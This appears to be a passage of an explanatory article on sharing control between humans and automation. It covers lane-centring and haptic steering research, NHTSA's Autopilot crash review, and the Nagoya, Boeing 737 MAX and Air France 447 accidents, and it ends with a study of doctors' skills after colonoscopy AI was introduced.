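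The experiment was designed mainly to test displays projected onto the view of the road. One group saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. An alert driver could spot a silent failure if a pedestrian had no box, or if the planned path ran straight through a pedestrian.

The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness. The planned path raised their trust, which is a concern when the path leads into a pedestrian. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over, but Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by improving awareness, which made a takeover more likely. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended, so those who had just caught a failure may have rated themselves higher because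 of it.

Sensors on the drivers' arms and legs recorded when their muscles tensed. Drivers with higher awareness took over earlier, but their muscles did not tense measurably earlier. With only 48 participants, the study could have missed a difference, but the result fits the view that a driver's first muscle response is a poor sign of understanding.

In an earlier experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, cited by Wang and colleagues, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving manually. None of the evidence above includes that comparison.

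A second experiment, reported in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), looked at what happens at the steering wheel during a silent failure. In a simulator, 24 people overtook slower traffic on a country road at 50 km/h while the car controlled the speed. In every automated run, the car also steered towards a motorcyclist it had supposedly failed to detect, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

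In some runs, the driver and the car steered together, each applying force to the wheel. The more these forces opposed each other, the less drivers felt that the car understood them. Drivers also reported feeling less in control when the wheel resisted them, and they liked gentle guidance that matched what they wanted to do. Resistance is a particular problem during a silent failure, because the driver has to overpower a car that is steering the wrong way.

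In the other runs, a light push on the wheel gave the driver full control. The car began to take control back once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second. That is convenient after a small correction, but a driver who steers away from the motorcyclist and then stops pushing could return control to software that still hasn't detected the motorcyclist.

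## Steering together or taking turns: owner surveys and simulator experiments

Cars on sale differ in much the same way as the two steering designs in George and colleagues' simulator. When a driver passing a wide lorry on a motorway steers half a metre away from it without leaving the lane, the lane centring stays on in some cars and switches off in others.

In *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues call lane centring "cooperative" if it stays on while the driver steers. At the time of their study, Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist worked this way. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stopped steering when the driver turned the wheel. A Tesla driver then had to switch the automated steering back on. Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only after the driver had re-centred the car in its lane and stopped steering.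 Even then there could be a delay, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024).

A driver who often steers a little alongside the car may step in sooner when it makes a mistake. But lane centring that switches off when the driver steers can't surprise drivers by steering when they think they are in sole charge.

### What 1,260 owners said

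Between August 2023 and March 2024, Mueller and colleagues surveyed 1,260 American owners who used their system at least sometimes, about 315 for each of the four makes. To exclude people who didn't know the systems, they showed respondents a picture of the dashboard and asked where to find, for example, the sign that the car was helping to steer. This task eliminated 1,491 people.

The owners watched three videos of a car of their own make driving with the automation on. One showed a clear road. In another, the car overtook a pickup and trailer that were touching the line between the lanes. In the last, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. After each video, owners said whether they would steer and how many hands they would have on the wheel.

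| | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane centring when the driver steers | Stops | Stops | Stays on | Stays on |
| Would steer to one side: clear road | 11% | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| Would steer to one side: steady pickup | 27% | 33% | 39% | 37% |
| Would steer to one side: weaving pickup | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| No hands on the wheel: clear road | 7% | 9% | 11% | 4% |
| No hands on the wheel: steady pickup | 8% | 10% | 7% | 4% |
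| No hands on the wheel: weaving pickup | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

After adjusting for what people said they would do without automation, Mueller and colleagues found that Ford and Nissan owners were 36% more likely to steer to one side on the clear road, 26% more likely beside the steady pickup and 29% more likely beside the weaving one. The clear-road figure is the least certain, with a margin of error from 3% to 77%.

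Ford and Nissan owners were also 40% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to keep their hands off the wheel beside the steady pickup, and 48% less likely beside the weaving one. The absolute differences are small because few owners of any make would have kept their hands off. Beside the weaving pickup, about 10% of Tesla and GM owners and 5% of Ford and Nissan owners would have done so.

Most owners of every make believed that their lane centring stayed on while they steered, but the Tesla and GM owners who believed this were wrong. The design therefore seems to influence drivers even when they don't understand it. In the IIHS summary, Mueller suggests that having to reactivate a system repeatedly makes drivers less willing to intervene. The misunderstanding is also a risk in itself, since a Tesla driver who steers around something and expects the car to carry on steering is making a mode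 error.

The survey recorded what people said they would do, and some may have said they would hold the wheel because they knew they should. People who like to steer may also be more likely to buy a Ford or a Nissan. The researchers adjusted for how often owners usually drove hands-free, but with only two makes of each design, another difference between the makes could explain the results. For example, they could not examine how hard each steering wheel resists the driver. They note that some systems stay on but push back so strongly that drivers complain of fighting them.

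A system can also allow drivers to steer without giving them a reason to. BlueCruise would have let the drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia steer along with it, but it also let them take their hands off the wheel. In the survey, 18% of Ford owners said they always used the system hands-free, compared with 8% of GM owners. Depending on the make, only 13% to 18% of owners said they preferred to be involved in the steering.

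An earlier experiment, *Take the Wheel* (Mok, Johns and colleagues, 2016), put 20 adults in a simulated car that weaved within its lane four times while driving itself. Ten could intervene only by pressing a button that switched the automation off. The other ten could also grab the wheel, correct the car and let go, after which the automation resumed. Nine of the ten drivers who could make these brief corrections intervened, compared with five of the ten who had only the button. Some drivers explained that the car wasn't driving badly enough to switch off. Of the five who intervened with only the button, four grabbed the wheel first, although it had no effect.

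The difference nearly disappeared when the researchers tested other age groups. Among high-school students, seven of ten intervened with brief corrections available and six of ten without. Among people aged 60 to 77, three of ten intervened in either case. Across all 60 drivers, 19 of 30 intervened with brief corrections available and 14 of 30 without, a gap that could be due to chance. Drivers also had full control for as long as they held the wheel, so the experiment tests easy turn-taking more than simultaneous steering.

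### NHTSA's Autopilot investigation

The US regulator examined Autopilot's response to steering as part of a larger investigation, EA22-002, which it closed in April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. The agency set aside about half of them, mostly because it lacked data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

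| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something in its path that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver apparently switched off the automatic steering without meaning to or noticing | 111 | 0 |

The 111 accidental switch-offs could happen because Autopilot resisted the driver's steering. If the driver pushed hard enough, the automatic steering switched off while cruise control kept the car at speed, and if the driver didn't notice the change, nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver's input. The accelerator override in Key Largo did the reverse, stopping the braking but leaving the steering on.

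NHTSA concluded that the design "can discourage drivers' involvement in the driving task". The other Level 2 systems it tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered and resumed it automatically afterwards. Super Cruise does fairly well by that standard, although Mueller and colleagues grouped it with Autopilot. The two comparisons suggest that it matters whether the automated steering stays on when the driver steers, and also how easily the driver can get it back.

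The conclusion about involvement is a judgement based on testing the cars, and NHTSA did not measure how willing drivers were to steer. The accidental switch-offs also did little harm compared with the collisions. The 55 crashes studied in detail caused one injury and no deaths. In the frontal collisions, drivers usually did nothing until it was too late. In 59 of the 109 cases with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds. A steering wheel that discourages small corrections could have contributed to that inattention, but the crash records can't show whether it did.

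Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023, about two million in the United States. According to NHTSA, the recall was meant to make the warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. Neither aim requires the automatic steering to stay on while the driver steers. NHTSA later opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that drivers could opt out of many of the new safeguards.

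### How haptic shared control works

Even cooperative lane centring usually leaves the driver with little to do. Some researchers want the driver and the car to steer together all the time, using what they call haptic shared control ("haptic" refers to the sense of touch). The motorised wheel that nudges the driver towards the middle of the lane is an example. In a simple version, the nudge grows with the gap between the angle the software has chosen and the wheel's actual angle:

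motor torque = stiffness × (software's target angle − actual angle)

The stiffness determines how much authority the car has. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared a weak setting of about 6 newton metres per radian with a strong one of about 18. If the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the target angle, the motor applies about 1 newton metre of torque at the weak setting and about 3 at the strong one. On a wheel 38 cm across, resisting that torque takes about as much force as holding up half a kilogram at the weak setting and 1.7 kg at the strong one.

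Drivers yield by relaxing their arms and overpower the motor by tightening their grip, without having to press a button or switch anything off. The same idea works for speed. Researchers at Delft University of Technology built an accelerator pedal that used the output of adaptive cruise control to guide the driver's foot.

### The debate at Delft

De Winter and colleagues based their 2022 paper on a debate they had held in front of students over ten years. David Abbink argues for haptic shared control, Joost de Winter argues for taking turns, and Bas Petermeijer tries to reconcile the two views.

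Abbink's main argument is that drivers who always feel what the car is doing will learn its limits and be ready when it fails. He compares this to riding a horse, in which horse and rider communicate through small forces. His best evidence is a simulator study published by Flemisch and colleagues in 2008, in which the automation failed silently just before a curve. The drivers who had been steering with the automation stayed in their lane, while all those who had left the steering to it drove off the road.

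De Winter replies that such a failure would be rare, since it combines a complete loss of sensing with the worst possible moment and a driver who doesn't know the system's limits. He adds that when serious failures do happen, investigators study them and engineers correct them. (He also points out that horse riding is difficult and dangerous.)

The Ford crashes weaken De Winter's reply, because a stationary car and a speed above 65 mph were enough for the system to fail silently. But they don't fully support Abbink either. A driver holding the wheel in San Antonio would have felt the car steering correctly down the middle of its lane, with no hint that it wasn't going to brake. A pedal that pushed back might have helped, but only if the sensors had detected the Honda.

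De Winter also thinks that drivers gain little from haptic shared control. In one simulator study on a narrow road, drivers stayed an average of 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with guidance and 8.7 cm without it. On a wider road, the averages were about 15 cm with guidance and 23 cm without it. Since automation can already keep a car in its lane better than people can, De Winter sees no point in involving the driver for a smaller improvement. Abbink regards these gains as a bonus and considers recovery from failures the main benefit.

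Steering together also creates problems that neither manual driving nor full automation has. If the software starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane, the two push the wheel in opposite directions. Software can try to predict the driver's intentions, but it will sometimes be wrong. According to Mueller and colleagues, some carmakers reduce the conflict by making the wheel resist firmly at first and then give way quickly as the driver keeps turning. That makes it easier for the driver to override the software, but it also makes the software less able to correct the driver's mistakes.

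When the driver and the software steer the same way, the forces on the wheel can be too small to feel. The driver then can't tell from the wheel whether the system is on, so the car needs a status light, and the driver has to remember to look at it. This undermines Abbink's claim that touch keeps drivers aware of what the automation is doing.

Drivers may also offset the extra safety by going faster. Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017), in *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, tested 24 people in a simulator on a winding road with a very narrow lane. According to the 2022 debate, the drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with guidance and 105.7 km/h without, a 7% increase that gives the car about 15% more kinetic energy. The speeding stopped when the guidance was designed to weaken above a set speed. Abbink accepts that drivers adapt in this way and argues that designers can plan for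 it, while De Winter would rather have the car limit the speed directly.

Abbink would accept taking turns once carmakers take responsibility for what happens while the automation is on. Until then, he argues, drivers need to stay involved because they get the blame.

### A thousand emergencies

De Winter supports his case with numbers from the experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, who tested emergency steering with 48 people in their twenties. The simulated car was travelling at 60 km/h when a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane and stopped about one second ahead, and the car then steered around it. One group of 16 drivers could turn the wheel, but this had no effect on the car, so the automation steered alone. The other two groups could push against the automation's guidance, which was strong for one group and weak for the other.

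The automation handled eight emergencies correctly for each driver and then failed without warning. For half the drivers in each group, it did not respond to an obstacle. For the rest, it steered towards oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

| Collisions | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
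| Automation did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Automation steered into traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

With weak guidance, drivers prevented more of the harmful manoeuvres but also spoiled more of the good ones. De Winter imagines 1,000 emergencies in which the automation steers correctly 990 times and harmfully 10 times. The expected number of collisions is then:

- Automation alone: 990 × 0/128 + 10 × 8/8 = 10
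- Strong guidance: 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 ≈ 55
- Weak guidance: 990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 ≈ 228

Repeating the calculation with less reliable automation gives these totals:

| Share of harmful manoeuvres | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 10% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 25% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 30% | 300 | 295 | 271 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

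The ranking reverses when the automation's failure rate in emergencies reaches about 26% to 27%. De Winter notes that automation alone would still cause the fewest collisions at 25%, and nobody would sell a system that failed that often in an emergency. His conclusion seems to hold on these figures.

But the harmful manoeuvres in the experiment happened when there was no emergency. A real car could make that mistake at any point in ordinary driving, so the number of false swerves depends on how far people drive, not on how many emergencies they face. Suppose a driver meets one genuine emergency of this kind every 100,000 km. De Winter's 1% then means one false swerve about every 10 million km. The ranking would start to reverse if the car swerved falsely more than about once every 275,000 km. Many cars are scrapped before they travel that far, so even one false swerve in a car's lifetime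 could cancel the advantage of excluding the driver.

The experiment is also too small to locate that point precisely. If the drivers with weak guidance had crashed in four of the eight harmful cases instead of three, weak guidance would have overtaken automation alone at 31% instead of 27%. The researchers programmed the automation to avoid every obstacle when it was working, which guaranteed its perfect score, and the drivers could not brake.

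Abbink doesn't think emergency systems belong in this debate, because they do something no driver could do in the time available. De Winter accuses him of excluding the cases in which automation does better. Abbink has a point, since a driver with one second left has little time to act usefully and may push the wheel the wrong way. The results are a reason to give a reliable machine priority in that last second, but they don't show who should steer before then.

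### When either one can miss the obstacle

An experiment by some of the same researchers compared ways of sharing control when both driver and machine could fail. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, had 11 people drive a simulated vehicle at 36 km/h along a track with ten obstacles per run. Two obstacles were invisible to the driver and two others were invisible to the automation. Each driver tried three arrangements:

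- Steering together, with haptic shared control.
- The automation steered, and the driver pressed a button to take over.
- The driver steered, and the automation took over when it predicted a collision.

| Collisions | Steering together | Driver takes over | Automation takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both could detect the obstacle | 1 of 198 | 5 of 198 | 3 of 198 |
| Only the automation could | 3 of 66 | 4 of 66 | 19 of 66 |
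| Only the driver could | 2 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Total | 6 of 330 | 10 of 330 | 22 of 330 |

A second controller helped with hidden obstacles. Drivers and the automation each hit all of the 20% of obstacles they couldn't detect when working alone, but together they hit 2% to 7% of the total.

The nine collisions with obstacles that both the driver and the automation could detect are more troubling. Driving alone, people avoided all 264 obstacles they could see, and the automation avoided all 24 it could detect. Sharing control therefore seems to have caused a few collisions that neither would have had alone. The numbers are small and the researchers could not test this difference statistically, but it is the most direct experimental sign of a failure that comes from sharing the task.

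Most of the 19 collisions in the worst experimental condition happened because drivers held on to the wheel while the automation tried to steer around something they couldn't see. A driver in that position can't tell whether the car has detected a hazard or made a mistake. Some pilots have fought their autopilots in much the same way.

Steering together had the fewest collisions overall, but the differences between the three totals could be due to chance. The only statistically clear difference in collisions was that automatic takeovers had more than the other two arrangements when the driver couldn't see the obstacle. Steering together produced smoother paths around the obstacles than either form of taking turns.

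Steering together looks better in these results than in the 48-person experiment, partly because drivers had about four seconds to react instead of one. Each side also missed one obstacle in five, so a backup was useful much more often than it would be on the road. The drivers knew to expect these failures and met an obstacle every few seconds, so the experiment is a poor guide to what they would do after months of uneventful driving, when complacency becomes a problem.

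### What the three researchers agree on

Petermeijer thinks both of his colleagues chose their evidence selectively. He accepts that holding the wheel could keep drivers engaged, but he finds little proof of it and warns that drivers could hold the wheel without paying attention. He also rejects De Winter's argument that automation must be safer because human error causes nearly all crashes. The law makes drivers responsible for controlling the car, so a crash counts as human error almost by definition.

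He cites his own test-track study, which compared the two designs using the same software. In the study, the car drove uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. Drivers who were taking turns took over, which switched the automation off, while those steering together pushed against the wheel and the automation stayed on. Either experience can be annoying, but drivers preferred steering together in this situation.

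The paper ends by proposing, as a hypothesis, a compromise that depends on how complex the surroundings are. In simple surroundings, the automation can warn drivers early enough to take over, so taking turns works better. In moderately complex ones, it may fail without warning, and steering together lets the driver correct it at once. In a crowded city centre, the driver may have to switch off either kind of system and drive manually. The researchers expect taking turns to suit a wider range of conditions as automation improves.

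However, complexity is only a rough guide to how much warning a driver will get. The motorway in San Antonio was straight and lit, but BlueCruise gave no warning of the stopped Honda. Petermeijer adds that taking turns needs proper safeguards, such as a car that can bring itself to safety. Level 2 cars aren't required to do this, even on the simplest roads.

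## Aircraft: Nagoya, the Boeing 737 MAX and Air France 447

A driver can feel lane centring turn the wheel the other way, but a pilot may not feel an autopilot's opposition, because the two can move different parts of the tail. At Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, a crew and their autopilot opposed each other this way for half a minute. The crash that followed killed 264 of the 271 people on board.

### Nagoya, 1994: elevator against stabiliser

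The horizontal surfaces of an airliner's tail raise and lower its nose. The larger one is the stabiliser, and the elevator is a hinged flap along its rear edge. Pilots move the elevator with the control column for quick corrections. If they have to keep pushing or pulling to hold the nose where they want it, they trim the aircraft by tilting the whole stabiliser a few degrees until the force on the column disappears.

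China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300-600R from Taipei, was approaching Nagoya after dark on April 26, with the first officer flying by hand. According to the Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer accidentally triggered the go lever at about 1,070 feet. This lever sets the aircraft up to abandon the landing and climb away (a go-around). It sits just below the thrust lever knob and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around the knob. Engine power rose, and the flight director, a display that guides the pilots' steering, changed to go-around mode.

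Within seven seconds the captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode. To do that, the crew had to select both a new vertical mode and a new horizontal one. The Commission thinks they probably tried pressing only the button for landing mode, which did nothing by itself.

Then one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The recordings don't show which pilot did it, but the crew may have hoped the autopilots would bring the aircraft back down to its normal approach path. Because go-around mode was still active, the autopilots tried to climb.

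The first officer kept pushing the nose down. His push overpowered the autopilot's hold on the elevator, but the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser and tilted it to raise the nose.

| Seconds after the slip | Event | Stabiliser (nose-up) | Elevator (nose-down) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | First officer triggers the go lever | 5.3° | 0° to 1° |
| 13 | Autopilots switched on | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| About 31 | Stabiliser close to its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° |
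| 52 | Aircraft close to stalling | 12.3° | 9.9° |

At first the two movements roughly cancelled out, and the aircraft flew level. It even began to descend when the first officer reduced power, so his pushing seemed to be working. But the stabiliser and elevator together have about three times the area of the elevator alone, so each degree of stabiliser movement had more effect than a degree of elevator movement. The first officer was gradually using up the elevator's travel to offset the stabiliser.

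The crew had little to warn them that the stabiliser was moving. Two wheels beside the thrust levers turned with it, but the cockpit was dark and the pilots were looking elsewhere. Airbus had designed an alarm, the "whooler", to sound when the stabiliser moved in either manual or automatic flight. British regulators asked that it sound less often during automatic landings, and Airbus responded by removing it whenever the autopilot was flying. The regulators' complaint was reasonable, but the change also silenced the alarm when the crew needed it.

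After 31 seconds the first officer switched the autopilots off. They stopped counteracting the pilots' inputs, but the stabiliser stayed where the autopilot had put it. The first officer told the captain, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

As the aircraft slowed, its angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air) grew. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. An automatic protection responded by adding engine power, but with the stabiliser in that position, the extra power also pushed the nose up. The captain took over, briefly reduced power, then gave up on landing and applied full thrust. The nose rose to about 52 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer's slip.

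### Why the crew thought they could push

The A300's autopilot stayed on in go-around mode when a pilot pushed the column with more than 15 kg of force, although in many other modes this would have switched it off. It responded in a third way while lining up with the approach path, when pilots could help it by pressing on the column. The captain had also flown Boeing 747s, and may have believed from that experience that he could safely overpower an autopilot.

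The same push could therefore disconnect the autopilot, assist it or set the pilot and autopilot working against each other, depending on the mode. The operating manual described overpowering the autopilot as a protection in case it malfunctioned, but also warned that doing so in go-around mode could be dangerous. It gave pilots no way to tell which advice applied.

Airbus knew about the danger from similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In June 1993 it offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the controls in go-around mode above 400 feet. It classed the change as "Recommended" rather than "Mandatory". China Airlines decided to install it the next time a flight computer needed repair, but none did in the ten months before the crash. The Commission concluded that the modification would have prevented the dangerous conflict between the two surfaces.

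After the crash, France ordered airlines to install the modification within 24 months, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 60 days. China Airlines finished by September 1994, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission. The NTSB (1994) asked the FAA to go further and require disconnection at any altitude and in any mode, and an alert that pilots would notice whenever the stabiliser moved. With the 400-foot limit, a crew holding the nose down during a very low go-around could still end up with the stabiliser tilted the wrong way.

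### The Boeing 737 MAX: software the pilots had not heard of

The Nagoya crew had switched on the autopilot they were working against, but the pilots of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft were flying by hand when software began to move the stabiliser.

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings that changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate by moving the stabiliser to push the nose down. Boeing also intended MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, the wing flaps were up and the measured angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

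When Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, its left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, gives a second-by-second account. The captain's control column began shaking to warn of a stall as soon as the aircraft lifted off, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. Once the crew raised the flaps, MCAS began to push the nose down.

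Pilots of a 737 trim with switches on the control column. Using them interrupted MCAS and moved the stabiliser back. It also reset the software, so if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS started again with its full allowance. If the pilots hadn't trimmed at all, MCAS would have stopped after one activation. A correction that was too short restored only part of the lost trim but still allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser further.

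In just over five minutes MCAS activated 21 times, and each time the captain or the first officer trimmed the nose back up. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who had been reading a checklist for unreliable airspeed. The captain did not mention the repeated trimming, and the KNKT could not determine whether he realised how much he had been trimming.

The first officer's corrections were much shorter. In the table, a lower trim setting means more nose-down trim. The captain had kept control by holding the setting above about 5 units.

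| Local time | MCAS pushes nose down for | First officer trims up for | Trim setting after MCAS | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 | Not stated |
| 6:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 6:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 6:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 | 42 kg |

The first officer said the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was OK. MCAS activated once more before the recording ended, one minute after the handover. All 189 people on board died.

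### What Boeing had assumed about the pilots

Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS. In 2016, Boeing had proposed leaving it out, and the FAA agreed. They reasoned that MCAS worked in the background without input from the crew, that pilots were unlikely ever to encounter it, and that existing procedures would deal with a malfunction. US rules also prohibit manuals from including information about things outside the crew's control.

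The existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser told pilots to use two cutout switches to stop all electric trimming. It described a stabiliser that keeps moving, but MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed, and could start again after a pause. The shaking column may also have drowned out the noise of the trim wheel turning. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped electric nose-down trimming. Boeing had disabled that function while MCAS was operating, so pilots who had no explanation for the trimming also could not stop it by pulling back.

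In its safety analysis, Boeing relied on the crew as the backup. Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds and then trim away the force on the column. The Lion Air captain reacted in under two seconds the first time, but he pulled on the column and did not use the trim switches until MCAS had been running for about ten seconds. At its normal rate, MCAS moved the stabiliser about 0.8 degrees in three seconds and could reach its 2.5-degree limit in nine.

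That limit had once been 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised it after flight tests showed that more movement was needed at low speed. In the simulator, however, Boeing's pilots had tested an unwanted activation only up to the smaller limit. They discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed a crew would undo each one completely. They did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off the stall warning and made the displays disagree.

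The analysis rated an unwanted activation as "major", a category for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. A more serious rating would have required Boeing to trace in detail how one broken part could lead to disaster, which might have exposed the reliance on a single sensor. Such faults were rare, but over 17 years Boeing had recorded 25 activations of the stall warning during or soon after take-off on 737s of all types, most of them caused by faulty angle-of-attack readings.

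### One crew that coped, and one that had been warned

The evening before the crash, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. The captain compared the displays, worked out that his were wrong and gave control to the first officer. When the captain looked down for the handbook, an off-duty pilot travelling in the cockpit told him the aircraft was diving. The first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold, and the captain eventually decided the stabiliser was running away. He used the cutout switches and turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight.

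This shows that human backup could work, but the crew needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the answer, and MCAS activated 12 times before they did. Three people were in the cockpit, and the captain had talked to an engineer about the replaced sensor before take-off. The crew reported the disagreeing displays and a warning light in the aircraft's log. The next crew did not know about the trim problem.

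On March 10, 2019, a 737 MAX flying as Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board (SKYbrary, *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*). By then Boeing had told airlines to use the cutout switches if a faulty sensor caused nose-down trimming. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019), the crew did so but then could not trim by hand. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail probably made the trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew seem to have restored the electric trim for help, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

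Telling pilots about the software was therefore not enough. Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and Boeing announced changes to the software in October 2019. MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed and would respond only once to an erroneous reading. It would also never move the stabiliser further than pilots could counter by pulling on the column, so they could again override the software even if they did not trim. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020 and required simulator training that covered MCAS.

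### Air France 447, 2009: a missing protection

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on June 1, 2009, when its automation disconnected. No automatic system opposed the pilots' inputs. The French investigation bureau, the BEA, described the flight's last minutes in its final report (2012).

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night. The captain had just gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in charge. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat said he had the controls.

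The A330's pilots steer with small sidesticks, and computers turn their inputs into movements of the control surfaces. Normally the computers also prevent a stall by limiting the aircraft's angle to the airflow, even if a pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Without reliable speed readings, the controls switched to a mode called alternate law, which lacks this protection. Pulling back could then stall the aircraft, as it could in an older one.

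The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed towards 38,000 feet while losing speed. A stall warning sounded briefly at the start, then again about 45 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, this time for almost a minute. The co-pilot applied full power and kept pulling. The aircraft stalled near the top of its climb and began to fall. As he pulled, the automatic trim moved the stabiliser from about 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed. The stabiliser had moved against the pilot's input at Nagoya and moved with it here, but in both cases it ended up in a position that made recovery harder.

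By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet per minute with its nose still up. None of the three pilots said that it had stalled.

The stall warning had become misleading by then. When the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the warning. If the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The stall warning at Nagoya had also stopped when the speed became too low to measure properly, though the wing was still stalled.

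The second co-pilot also had a problem of shared control, because the two sidesticks are not connected and he could not feel that his colleague was pulling back. On the A300 and the 737, each pilot's column moves with the other's.

The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died. The speed readings had recovered within about a minute. The official procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a set nose angle and engine power, which is close to leaving the aircraft alone. The BEA reviewed 13 earlier cases of lost speed readings on similar Airbuses, and none had ended in a crash. The sudden handover was therefore survivable, but survival depended on what the pilot at the controls did in the first minute.

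### Does automation erode skill?

The investigation of Air France 447 found that the co-pilots had never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, so they may have lacked the skill in the first place. Many commentators use the accident as evidence of a slightly different problem, that automation has made pilots forget how to fly, which is the fading of skill that Bainbridge predicted.

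The same question applies to the Lion Air first officer. Instructors had noted trouble with his manual handling as early as 2013, and again in 2016 and 2017. He might have struggled even after years of flying by hand. De Winter and colleagues see this difficulty in the research on pilots generally, since poor simulator performance could mean that a pilot has forgotten a skill or never practised it enough.

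Most of the pilot studies, including the comparison of short-haul and long-haul pilots above, are correlational. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual control in a simulator correlated with how much they had recently flown by hand. This is consistent with skill fading without practice, but pilots who are good at flying by hand may also choose to do it more.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was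 flying did worse on these tasks.

This matches older laboratory work cited by de Winter and colleagues, in which people remembered how to track a moving target better than the steps of a procedure. It also matches the accidents, such as the Lion Air crash, where the first officer could not recall the first steps for unreliable airspeed and took minutes to find the checklist, although it was listed on the handbook's cover. If pilots mainly lose the ability to diagnose problems, a few extra hand-flown landings will only partly restore it.

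Budzyń and colleagues (2025) made a more direct before-and-after comparison, studying doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The AI highlights possible polyps on the screen. The study measured how often doctors working without the AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, before and after their clinics introduced it.

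| Examinations | Number | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 25.3% |

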